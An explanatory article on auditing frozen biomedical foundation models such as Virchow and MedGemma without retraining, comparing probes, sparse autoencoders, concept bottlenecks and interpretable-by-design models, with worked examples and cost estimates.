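# Auditing pretrained biomedical foundation models without retraining, and how far interpretability methods transfer between models

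## What are biomedical foundation models, and what does it mean to audit one?

A foundation model is a large neural network trained once on broad data and then reused for many tasks. Biomedical foundation models learn from medical images, measurements of cells and molecules, or clinical text. Developers used to build a separate network for each diagnosis, each with its own large set of labelled cases. Foundation models mostly learn without labels, through exercises made from the data itself, such as filling in a hidden part of an image, so they need far fewer labelled cases for each later task.

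Building on a foundation model can greatly reduce the number of labelled samples needed for a particular task. The company Paige trained a specialised prostate cancer detector on 66,713 labelled tissue blocks. Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*, built a general cancer detector on top of Paige's foundation model, Virchow, using 35,387 samples, of which 2,829 were labelled prostate samples. They compared the detectors by area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen cancerous sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. On prostate tissue, the general detector's AUC was slightly lower than the specialist's, at 0.980 against 0.995.

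Training produces a network whose inner workings nobody designed and whose internal numbers have no labels. A post-hoc audit examines the finished model, without retraining it, to find out what its outputs depend on.

### From a piece of tissue to a diagnosis

A scanned microscope slide contains billions of pixels, too many for Virchow to process at once, so software first cuts it into square tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, each about a tenth of a millimetre across. Virchow divides each tile into 256 smaller squares and computes a list of 1,280 numbers for each square, plus one more list for the whole tile.

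These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives into new ones, called its activations for that input. The model's weights determine how each layer combines the numbers. Virchow has 632 million weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every tile, while the activations differ from tile to tile.

At the end of the stack, Vorontsov and colleagues take the list for the whole tile and append the average of the other 256 lists. The resulting list of 2,560 numbers is the embedding, which represents the tile in any later software. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues point out in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* that the individual numbers in an embedding have no clear meaning, but together they sort tissue in ways a pathologist would recognise. When Vorontsov and colleagues reduced Virchow's embeddings of colorectal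 cancer images to their main axes of variation, the first axis roughly picked out the malignant cells.

A tumour classifier can now be very small. In its simplest form it is

p = σ(w · z + b)

where z is the embedding, w is a list of 2,560 weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training the classifier on labelled tiles adjusts w and b, which is 2,561 numbers, and leaves Virchow's 632 million alone. A model whose weights stay unchanged while people use or study it is called frozen. The same small classifier doubles as a research instrument under the name of linear probe: if a weighted sum can tell tumour from normal tissue, then the embedding must carry that information in an easily readable form.

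Doctors need an answer about a whole specimen, so Vorontsov and colleagues kept Virchow frozen and trained another network, an aggregator, to combine the embeddings of all the specimen's tiles into one probability of cancer. The aggregator reached an AUC of 0.950 across sixteen cancer types. They then trained other aggregators on the frozen model's embeddings to predict nine biomarkers, which are molecular traits of a tumour that laboratories normally establish by sequencing or special stains. On seven of the nine, these aggregators did better than ones trained on embeddings from three rival encoders.

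A tool built on a frozen encoder (a model that turns inputs into embeddings) gets its information about the tissue only from those embeddings, so a weakness in the encoder can affect every such tool. Virchow's training slides, for instance, came from a single cancer centre with few types of scanner. But a given classifier may not use everything in an embedding. If the embedding contains information about which scanner made the image, for example, the weights in w may cancel it out. An auditor who has examined only the encoder therefore cannot say what a particular diagnostic tool relies on, and finding no problem in one tool is little evidence that the next is sound.

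The alternative to freezing a model is fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data so that its weights change. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google made its medical language model MedGemma this way, starting from its general-purpose model Gemma 3. It trained the image-reading part further on over 33 million medical image–text pairs, mixed into the original training data at a weight of 2% so that the model would keep its older abilities. Fine-tuning MedGemma again on narrower tasks halved its errors in retrieving information from electronic health records. Because each round changes the weights, an auditor cannot assume that findings about an earlier version still hold.

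### The kinds of model

Pathology has the most models. Virchow, UNI and GigaPath learn from tissue images alone, while CONCH learns from images with captions. The encoders compared in *AI-Based Prognostic Risk Stratification of Adult-Type Diffuse Glioma Patients from H&E-Stained Slides* range from about 22 million to 1.1 billion weights, with embeddings of 384 to 1,536 numbers. Virchow's successor, Virchow2, learned from over 3.1 million slides, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*.

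Radiology models are more fragmented because X-rays, CT and MRI produce images with different formats and dimensions. Most cover a single type of imaging, and the survey *Prompt Mechanisms in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes comprehensive models for three-dimensional scans as still under development. MedSigLIP, the image encoder in MedGemma, spans several specialties, and Google also released it separately.

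Single-cell models take in a measurement of how active thousands of genes are in one cell. The two best-known are scGPT and Geneformer. According to *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), scGPT, which was trained on over 33 million cells, uses the activity values, while Geneformer receives the cell's genes ordered by activity. Both learn by predicting parts of the input that the developers have hidden.

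Protein language models such as Meta's ESM-2 treat a protein as a sentence of amino acids and learn to fill in missing ones. DNA models do something similar with the letters of the genome. Chromatin models predict from a stretch of DNA how the cell packages it, for example which parts are open for proteins to bind.

Medical language models read and write text, and many now accept images too. MedGemma's first release handled flat images such as X-rays and single slices of a scan. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that also handles whole CT and MRI volumes and whole pathology slides. Medical language models are the only models in this list that can give reasons in words, which an auditor can also check.

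### What an audit can examine

In the simplest kind of audit, the auditor changes a model's input and observes the effect on its output, for example by covering a hospital's marker on an X-ray or deleting a line from a patient's chart. This requires only query access, also called black-box access, which lets the auditor submit inputs and see results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that such access is the minimum for an informative audit and that it has real advantages. An auditor can query a model as often as needed, which is hardly possible with a human decision-maker, and the results show how the system behaves. However, they cover only the inputs tried, so the audit can miss a cue that nobody thought to test.

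A different kind of audit examines the model's activations. A linear probe can show that a layer's activations encode the patient's sex, but to learn whether the output depends on that information, the auditor has to intervene, for example by removing it and running the rest of the computation (an ablation). Many such audits first use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that breaks the activations into more recognisable parts. Reading activations does not change the model. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes code that records the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs as usual.

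This requires more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "grey-box" for limited views of a model's inner workings, such as embeddings or activations, and "white-box" for full access, including the weights and the ability to fine-tune. In an intermediate arrangement, the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. This would allow ablations at any layer and may suit a company that guards its model closely.

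Auditing a pathology encoder often requires less access than these categories suggest, because the embedding is the encoder's ordinary output. Kim and colleagues decompose embeddings from Virchow2, alter them, and feed the altered versions to a tumour classifier to see how its output changes. This requires access to the embeddings and the classifier, but not to Virchow2's earlier layers. A hospital cannot run this test on a purchased product that returns only "cancer, 93%".

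The third thing to audit, for language models, is the reasons the model writes for its answers. An auditor can test these with query access alone, by changing a cited fact in the input and seeing whether the answer changes. Checking the reasons against the model's internal computation also requires access to its activations.

Terms for levels of access are not standardised. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for the access an organisation has when it deploys somebody else's model. The organisation holds the prompts, logs and records of what the system did, but not the model's internals. A hospital could therefore have complete grey-box access in this sense and still be unable to read the model's activations. The papers also differ on training data, which *AI Forensics* counts as part of white-box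 access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that white-box access typically excludes it. It seems safer to name the items an auditor holds.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it identifies what the output depended on. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

A language model might recommend a non-penicillin antibiotic for a patient with an infection and say it chose the drug because the patient's chart records a penicillin allergy. An auditor can test this plausible explanation by deleting the allergy from the chart and asking again. If the model switches to penicillin, the result supports the stated reason. If it recommends the same drug, the allergy was not necessary to the answer, and the model may simply have reproduced the drug that most often goes with this infection in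 its training text. The allergy could still have played a role, because it and the habit might each have been enough to produce the answer. But if the model ignored the allergy, it could recommend penicillin to another allergic patient whose infection is usually treated with it.

Doctors' approval of an explanation is thus evidence only that it is plausible. Metzger and colleagues argue that the explanations language models write before answering reflect whatever account seems to fit best and are not a reliable guide to the information the model used. Explanations drawn from a model's activations have the same problem. Metzger and colleagues imagine a model that suggests acute heart failure while its internal features for "interstitial edema" and "cardiomegaly on chest x-ray" are active. A cardiologist would find those features plausible, but only an intervention could show that the suggestion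 depended on them.

An explanation can also be faithful to the model but medically absurd. For example, "the model called this tissue normal because of a fold in the slide" makes no medical sense, but it may accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Audits are meant to expose such shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label without being medically relevant. A faithful explanation does not make the model's answer right. Metzger and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as tools for auditing, not for clinical validation, since they can help explain a recommendation but cannot establish that it is correct or safe.

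### What it means for an explanation to transfer

Audits take work, and new models appear every few months, so it would help if the results of one audit carried over to another model. People use "transfer" loosely to mean at least three different things.

Method transfer means that a procedure gives useful results when rerun from scratch on another model. For example, *Separability of histopathology foundation model embeddings of stimulated Raman histology images* fits the same kind of linear probe separately to eleven frozen pathology encoders to test how well each distinguishes lung cancer subtypes. In radiology, *Sparse Autoencoders For Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* applies one autoencoder method to BiomedParse, a biomedical model, and DINOv3, a general-purpose one, using 909,873 CT and MRI slices. In the best case, ten of the resulting features recovered 87.8% of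 performance on downstream tasks. *P3CA* (2026) runs a single procedure on four encoders, including DINOv3 and the pathology model GigaPath, without modifying them.

Feature agreement is the claim that two models, analysed separately, contain matching features. For example, researchers might decompose Virchow2 and UNI independently and find in each a feature that responds to lymphocytes and is strong on the same tiles.

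Tool transfer means that a tool built on one model works on another without being rebuilt. For example, a tumour probe trained on Virchow2's embeddings would transfer to UNI if it also worked on UNI's embeddings without changing its weights.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the others, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose that model B's embedding of every tile is model A's embedding turned by a fixed rotation R, so that z_B = R z_A. The two models then carry exactly the same information. A probe trained afresh on B can do just as well as the one on A, with weights w_B = R w_A, because rotating both lists leaves their product unchanged:

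w_B · z_B = w_A · z_A

The features also match one for one. But applying A's original probe to B computes w_A · R z_A, which is generally unrelated to tumours. Method transfer and feature agreement are therefore perfect in this example, but tool transfer fails. Real encoders can also produce embeddings of different sizes, and a probe with 768 weights cannot be applied to an embedding of 1,536 numbers.

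Method transfer is the weakest evidence of the three. One could train a sparse autoencoder on a chest X-ray model and another on a protein model and get sensible features from both, even if the two sets of features had nothing in common. Tool transfer can succeed on a single coarse distinction, such as tumour against fat, even when most of the two models' finer features have no counterpart in each other.

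*SCALE* (2026) reports a set of visual concepts, learned from 141.1 million tissue tiles, that can be reused across prediction tasks and cancer types. All the concepts come from one foundation model's representations, so the reuse is within that model. Kim and colleagues write that their framework generalises across pathology foundation models because it needs only embeddings. This is a reasonable argument that the method transfers, but they applied the autoencoder only to Virchow2.

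## Why audit a finished model instead of training an interpretable one?

A hospital that wants to know what a diagnostic model relies on can examine the model it already has or look for one that is interpretable by design. The structure of an interpretable model forces it to reach its output through steps a person can inspect, such as a short list of rules or a separate score for each region of an image.

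The main practical argument for auditing an existing model is that the audit does not change it. A tumour detector that has passed a clinical validation study gives the same outputs after an audit as before, so the study still applies. A replacement needs a new study, even if it is better. Few outsiders could train a replacement anyway. A hospital that obtains Virchow2's weights, for example, does not also receive the slides used to train it.

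Researchers can also reuse one analysis across many tools. Once they have built a dictionary (the full set of features that a sparse autoencoder has learned) for Virchow2, they can use it to study every classifier that takes Virchow2's embeddings. They must still check which features each classifier uses.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that medicine and criminal justice should use interpretable models from the start instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. She defines an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the original. The imitation cannot be perfect, because then nobody would need the original. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%.

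Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs may misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin points out that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not use race.

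She also objects to saliency maps, the heat maps that mark which parts of an image influenced a classifier, because they don't show what the classifier did with those parts. In her example, a photograph's map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "flute".

Rudin denies that making a model interpretable generally makes it less accurate. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved predictions more than any change of algorithm did.

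These examples all use tables whose columns already have a meaning, unlike the pixels of a tissue slide. For images, Rudin makes the weaker claim that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Her argument about imitation also seems weaker against ablation, which measures the original network directly.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends the objection to the tools that auditors now use. Ordinary training rewards a network only for good predictions, so nothing pushes it to compute with units a person would recognise. A probe alone therefore cannot show what the network uses, and a sparse autoencoder may reconstruct the activations well from features that play no part in the computation. Covering part of an input may produce an input unlike any in the network's training data, in which case the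 network's response is weak evidence of how it treats normal inputs.

They add that two equally accurate models can work in different ways, so even a faithful explanation may describe a mechanism that arose by chance in one training run. This matters a great deal to a biologist who hopes to learn about cells from a model, but less to a hospital, which needs to know about the particular model it uses.

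Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that many systems are already in use or closed to outsiders. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that people can only add explanations to these systems afterwards. It also cites an empirical comparison in two areas of public policy, which found that interpretable models were not necessarily easier to explain than black boxes. Another reply is that designers can be wrong about their own models. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg, who call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". The survey adds that post-hoc methods often work on interpretable models too, so they are one way to verify that claim.

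### Models that are interpretable by design

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, to show that interpretability need not limit a large model. It descends from the concept bottleneck model, a network that first scores a list of human concepts and then computes its answer from the scores. For a chest X-ray, the concepts might be "enlarged heart" and "fluid in the lungs". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compared such networks with ordinary ones in which researchers used linear probes to look for the same concepts after training. The average correlation between predicted and true concept values was 0.84 in the bottleneck models and 0.72 with the probes.

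A bottleneck needs concept labels in its training data. Guide Labs therefore built a labelling system that tagged over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with more than 33,000 concepts. Steerling-8B's score for each possible output token is a sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model forms the unnamed concepts itself during training, and the remainder is whatever the concepts do not capture. The model computes its output from this sum, so each concept's contribution is exact. Steerling-8B is also trained to fill in hidden tokens, so an auditor can hide part of its input and the result will still resemble the inputs it was trained on. This answers the objection about covered inputs.

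The accuracy results are mixed. The base model averages 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, while six open models of similar size average between 48.2% and 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, it averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparable models average about 45%. The comparison models used 2 to 16 times as much compute and different data, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of interpretability on accuracy. Madsen and colleagues also trained families of smaller models with and without the concept module. They report a small effect that stays the same as the models get larger, though some of the fitted values have wide error margins.

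It is also only partly readable. In the instruction-following version, the concepts account for about 89% of the size of the output scores, but this includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones by three to one. The developers tried removing the part of the computation that bypasses the concepts, but kept it because removing it hurt the model's abilities too much.

Steerling-8B also illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's warning. Its designers expected that adding a concept's own direction to the activations would make the model write about that concept. When they tried this on a late checkpoint, text quality dropped substantially, and roughly a third of concepts never became active at any strength, a problem they link to rarer concepts. They needed an experiment on the trained network to discover that its structure did not guarantee the behaviour, and they then had to add training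 for this kind of intervention.

In *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models for Retinal Fundus Images*, Ofosu Mensah, Roa and colleagues (2026) trained Dual-IFM from scratch on 802,360 photographs of the back of the eye. The network scores small patches of each photograph separately for each disease, then averages the patch scores to make its prediction. A map of these scores therefore accurately shows which regions counted towards the diagnosis.

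RETFound, the most widely used retinal foundation model, has over 303 million weights, while Dual-IFM has 18.3 million. With both encoders frozen and a linear classifier on top, Dual-IFM did better on five of seven datasets. After fine-tuning, it did better on three. On FIVES, a dataset covering several eye diseases, fine-tuned Dual-IFM reached 0.881 and RETFound 0.936. The smaller, interpretable model is competitive, but a clinic interested in a particular disease might still lose some accuracy by choosing it.

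Dual-IFM's maps located visible damage better than post-hoc heat maps of RETFound did. Ofosu Mensah and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring patches in each image and checked how many contained lesions marked by experts. The precision was 0.674 for Dual-IFM and 0.384 for RETFound. This is good evidence that Dual-IFM's maps are more useful to a doctor, but weaker evidence that RETFound's maps are unfaithful, since RETFound may really have relied on something other than the lesions.

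Dual-IFM's other interpretable component did less well. The network places every image on a two-dimensional map, where images of similar disease severity should lie close together. Neighbours on this map predicted severity with an average AUC of 0.76. The researchers also applied t-SNE, a standard visualisation method, to two similar networks afterwards, and the resulting maps reached 0.89 and 0.88.

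### Converting an existing model

Maser, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once to Explain*, describe a way to get an interpretable image encoder without training one from nothing. Their method, ALOE, makes a copy of an existing encoder and replaces most of its ordinary units with B-cos units. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds a constant. A B-cos unit has no constant and computes

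output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (ŵ · x)

where ŵ is w scaled to length one, and cos(x, w) measures how closely the input points in the same direction as the weights. ALOE sets B to 2, so a unit responds strongly only when its input resembles its weights. This pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task.

For any one image, the whole network then reduces to a single multiplication, y = W(x)x. Multiplying each pixel by its entry in W(x) gives that pixel's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the output. However, W(x) depends on the image, so an auditor cannot tell from these contributions what the network would do if the pixels changed.

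Replacing the units disturbs the copy's behaviour, so Maser and colleagues train it to match the original again. They show both networks the same unlabelled images and adjust the copy so that its embeddings and its activations at three depths point in the same directions as the original's. They tested this on general-purpose encoders, including DINOv3 and SigLIP2. The copies stayed within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of everyday photographs. The copies' explanations also scored 16 to 30 points higher than post-hoc heat maps of the originals on a test of whether an explanation highlights the right object.

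If the same held for a pathology encoder, conversion would answer much of Rudin's criticism with only a small loss in performance. But the converted encoder would have different weights, so a hospital would have to validate it again, and its explanations would not show what the original had relied on in earlier diagnoses. An average loss below one point could also hide a larger loss on a rare cancer.

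### Concept bottlenecks added afterwards

Post-hoc concept bottlenecks fall between the two approaches. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) keep the encoder frozen and train a small layer that turns its embeddings into concept scores. A simple classifier then predicts the diagnosis from those scores. They report that this works for any neural network without loss of performance, and that the concepts can come from other datasets or from written descriptions. In a user study, people improved the models by giving feedback on concepts, without retraining or new data.

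The encoder stays the same but the classifier is new, so the concept scores can explain the new classifier's predictions but not those of an older diagnostic tool that uses the same encoder. In one common variant, the classifier receives the original activations alongside the concept scores. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that this preserves accuracy but reduces faithfulness, because the classifier can make predictions without using the concepts.

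Good accuracy is not evidence that the concepts mean what their labels suggest. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept scores with randomly weighted sums of the activations. On a standard set of photographs in 100 categories, bottlenecks with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size.

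A little algebra explains this. Suppose the embeddings z vary along only r independent directions, so that z = Us, where s is a list of r numbers. Random "concepts" are c = Pz, where P is a table of random weights. If there are at least r of them, one can generally solve for s and recover the whole embedding:

z = U(PU)⁺c

where (PU)⁺ is the matrix that undoes multiplication by PU. A classifier trained on c can therefore reconstruct whatever it needs from the embedding, even though no entry in c means anything.

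Schmalwasser and colleagues then used artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew the true concepts. They trained the concept layer on pictures showing the same concepts in a different visual style. The final classifier still identified every shape correctly. When they replaced it with a fixed classifier that applied the true rule linking concepts to shapes, accuracy fell to 21%. The trained classifier had learned to compensate for concept scores that were often wrong.

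Automatic labels from an object detector caused a similar problem. The trained classifier was again almost perfect, but the fixed one scored 4%, barely above chance. Yet when the researchers flipped 25% of the correct labels at random, the fixed classifier still scored 98%. Random mistakes largely cancel out during training, but the layer learns the wrong concept when mistakes are consistent, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water.

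The most useful result for an auditor is a warning test that needs no concept labels on the target images. The auditor trains a simple classifier to tell the concept examples from the images the model will be used on. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less the auditor should trust the concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that, across their artificial datasets, this separation had a correlation above 0.9 with the errors in the concept scores. A pathology laboratory could run the test before applying concepts from a teaching atlas to its own slides, although the evidence so far comes from shapes on a white background.

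Newer concept bottleneck models are designed to avoid concepts taken from outside sources. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts candidate concepts from the encoder's own representation and uses a multimodal language model to describe and score them. The labels then depend on the language model's outputs, which could be consistently wrong.

### What auditing without retraining costs

The published costs of the new and converted models vary enormously.

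| Model | What the developers trained | Compute or data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | A whole language model | About 161,000 GPU-hours on A100s for the first 1.2 trillion tokens, then 150 billion more tokens | Madsen and colleagues |
| Dual-IFM | A whole retinal encoder | About 1,050 GPU-hours (eight H100s for 5 days and 11 hours) | Ofosu Mensah and colleagues |
| ALOE | A converted copy of an encoder | About 3 million unlabelled images, shown 40 times; SigLIP2 originally used about 10 billion images | Maser and colleagues |

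An audit with a sparse autoencoder leaves the original model alone, but it does involve training the autoencoder. This needs one table of weights to turn an embedding into feature strengths and another to turn the strengths back into an embedding. For embeddings of width d and a dictionary of m features, that is about 2dm weights. Virchow's list for a whole tile has 1,280 numbers, so a dictionary of 10,240 features needs

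2 × 1,280 × 10,240 ≈ 26 million weights

or about 4% of Virchow's 632 million. The size rises quickly with the width. For Virchow's full embedding of 2,560 numbers, keeping eight features for every number, the autoencoder has about 105 million weights, or 17% of the encoder.

Running the encoder takes far more computation than training the autoencoder. One pass through a network takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each list of numbers it processes. Virchow processes 257 lists per tile, which takes about 3.2 × 10¹¹ operations. One training step for the smaller autoencoder takes about six operations per weight, or 1.6 × 10⁸ for the same tile, about two thousand times fewer.

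Encoding 100 million tiles would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Steerling-8B's published figures imply that each of its GPUs ran at around 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and at that speed the encoding would take about 80 GPU-hours. Reading the slides and cutting them into tiles would take more time. A laboratory that has already saved its embeddings can skip all of this.

Storage needs depend on how much detail the auditor wants. At two bytes per number, the whole-tile lists for 100 million tiles take 256 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Saving all 257 lists for each tile would take about 66 terabytes for a single layer. An auditor who wants to compare layers has to store more or run the encoder again.

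The scarcest resource is probably expert time. If a pathologist spent two minutes per feature looking at example tiles and choosing a name, 10,240 features would take about 340 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Naming only the features that a particular classifier uses would be quicker, but the next classifier may need another round of labelling, which would reduce the saving from sharing one dictionary among many tools.

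Audits that use only a model's inputs and outputs avoid all of this, but they require repeated predictions. For example, covering each of the 256 squares in one Virchow tile in turn takes 257 runs of the encoder, including one on the intact tile.

The problem is worse for tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables such as patient records. A conventional model trains once on the user's table and then needs little compute to make predictions. A tabular foundation model is already trained and takes the user's labelled rows as input for every prediction, so setup takes almost no compute but each prediction takes a lot.

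*The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* measures the effect with permutation importance, a standard test that shuffles one column at a time and records how much accuracy falls. With five shuffles per column, the example required 26 times as many predictions as running the model once on the test rows. It took 104 seconds on a laptop for a table of only 1,000 rows, far longer than a random forest (a conventional model made of many decision trees) would need. Methods that compute a separate explanation for every patient would need much more computation. Sending many altered rows in one call saves time because the model then processes the labelled rows fewer times.

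Leave-one-covariate-out removes a column, refits the model and compares its accuracy before and after. For a random forest, this took ten times as long as permutation importance, which shuffles the column instead. For the tabular foundation model TabICL, the two tests took about the same time, because refitting only means supplying the labelled rows again without that column. This makes leave-one-covariate-out more attractive, but it measures how well the model could manage without the column, whereas permutation importance measures how much the current model relies on it. The refitted model may do quite well if another column carries the same information, so an auditor who chooses leave-one-covariate-out for its speed could miss a column that the model in use depends on heavily.

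## How are the internal features of a frozen model found and tested?

To audit the inside of a frozen model, researchers must find its features and test whether the output depends on them. Features are directions in the model's activations that each respond to one recognisable property of the input. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders help researchers find them. To test them, researchers use ablation, activation patching or steering to change the activations, then measure how the output changes.

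### Linear probes

An auditor can train a linear probe on a pathology encoder's activations at one layer to find out whether they record which of two scanners made an image. The auditor judges the probe by how well it does on new patients, because a probe on 1,024 numbers has 1,025 adjustable values and can generally fit any two-way labelling of 1,025 images, even a random one. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where in the model the scanner information becomes easy to read.

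A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that any diagnostic tool uses it. The usual comparisons between pathology encoders have the same limit. They measure what can be decoded from frozen embeddings by training probes or aggregators on them (*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models*, 2026).

Probes also need labels, so, like tests that change a model's inputs, they can only find what the auditor already suspects.

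### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features without labeled data. They use them because the individual numbers in a layer, called neurons, rarely correspond to one property each. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlaps cause little interference as long as only a few properties are present in any one input. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the separate directions.

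Let x be an activation with d numbers, and let the dictionary have m features. The encoder computes one score per feature:

a = Wx + c

where W is a table of weights and c a list of constants. The TopK rule keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, along with any negative ones:

f = ReLU(TopK(a))

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few features that remain:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

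Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its strength on this input, and b is a constant list. The loss is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to make this loss small over a large collection of saved activations.

An older design has no TopK rule and adds a penalty to the loss instead. Metzger and colleagues write it as

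L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|f₁| + … + |f_m|)

where α sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The penalty also weakens features that ought to be active. If a feature's true strength is 3 and it overlaps with no other, the strength that minimises (3 − f)² + αf is 3 − α/2, so with α = 1 the autoencoder reports 2.5. TopK avoids this and lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly. JumpReLU autoencoders instead learn a threshold that a feature's score must pass. Metzger and colleagues also describe autoencoders that researchers train to preserve the model's final output when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

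None of these losses rewards features for being understandable to people. Gujral, who worked on protein models, told MIT News that interpretability is a by-product of making the representation very sparse.

The researcher has to choose m and k. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, trained TopK autoencoders of several sizes on two models of gene activity, scGPT and the smaller scVI. All of them reconstructed the embeddings with an R² above 0.95 (1 would be perfect), so reconstruction was little help in choosing a size. For scVI, the larger dictionaries had more dead features, which never activate, and fewer important genes per feature. Claye and colleagues chose 5,000 features with 80 active for scGPT, whose embeddings have 512 numbers, and 500 features with 8 active for scVI, whose embeddings have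 50.

Each autoencoder covers only one layer, so auditing a whole network requires several. Metzger and colleagues estimate that, for large language models, training an autoencoder on tens of billions of activations typically takes 500 to 3,000 GPU-hours.

### A worked example

In a toy example, an encoder represents each tissue tile with three numbers, and a dictionary contains one feature each for dense nuclei, irregular glands and mucus. The features are orthonormal, meaning their directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. Here, each feature lies along one of the three axes.

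One tile has the activation (3, 2, 0.5), so the encoder's scores are 3 for nuclei, 2 for glands and 0.5 for mucus. With k = 2, the TopK rule drops mucus. The decoder returns (3, 2, 0), and the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25.

Now add a tumour classifier with weights (0.2, 0.5, 0) and no constant. It gives

p = σ(0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 2) = σ(1.6) ≈ 0.83

The classifier gives the same output for the reconstruction as for the original activation because its weight on mucus is zero. If that weight were 2, the output would be σ(2.6) ≈ 0.93 for the original activation but still 0.83 for the reconstruction. An autoencoder can therefore have a small reconstruction error and still lose information that a classifier uses.

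Real dictionaries have far more features than the activation has dimensions, so the features cannot all be at right angles, and several combinations of them may produce the same activation. For example, with two dimensions and the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) is exactly 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or exactly 5 of the third. A rule that favours sparsity selects the third feature alone. If the tile in fact showed two separate properties that often occur together, the autoencoder would have merged them into one feature. This is one reason researchers dispute how far such features reflect the model's own organisation.

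### BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders

TopK gives every input the same number of features, although a tile full of different tissues probably takes more features to describe than a tile of plain fat. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch instead of to each input. For example, a batch might contain the tile above and a simpler one with scores (2.5, 0.3, 0.1). With k = 2, TopK keeps two scores from each tile, and the total squared error is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the six scores (3, 2.5, 2 and 0.5), so the complex tile gets three features and the simple one gets one. The total squared error falls to 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10.

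The batch rule makes a tile's features depend on the other tiles in its batch. An audit should give the same result for a tile every time, so after training, developers usually replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches.

Matryoshka autoencoders address two problems with large dictionaries. As a dictionary grows, a general feature such as "gland" tends to split into many special cases. The general feature can also fail to activate on some tiles where it applies. If the dictionary has a feature for "cancerous gland", the autoencoder uses that feature alone to keep the number of active features low, so "gland" does not activate on the tiles where an auditor would most expect it.

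A Matryoshka autoencoder trains several nested dictionaries together. If x̂₍ₘ₎ is the reconstruction that uses only the first m features, the loss is a sum such as

L = ‖x − x̂₍₁₀₀₎‖² + ‖x − x̂₍₁₀₀₀₎‖² + ‖x − x̂₍₁₀₀₀₀₎‖²

The first 100 features must reconstruct the activation reasonably well on their own, so they tend to capture broad properties. Later features can then add detail without replacing the broad ones. The full dictionary usually has a somewhat larger reconstruction error as a result.

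### How features get names

An autoencoder's features are numbered but not named. The simplest way to name one is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. If the top twenty image tiles all show fat cells, the feature probably responds to fat. But its more typical, weaker activations might come from any pale, empty area, so the auditor should also look at tiles that activate it weakly and tiles that don't activate it at all.

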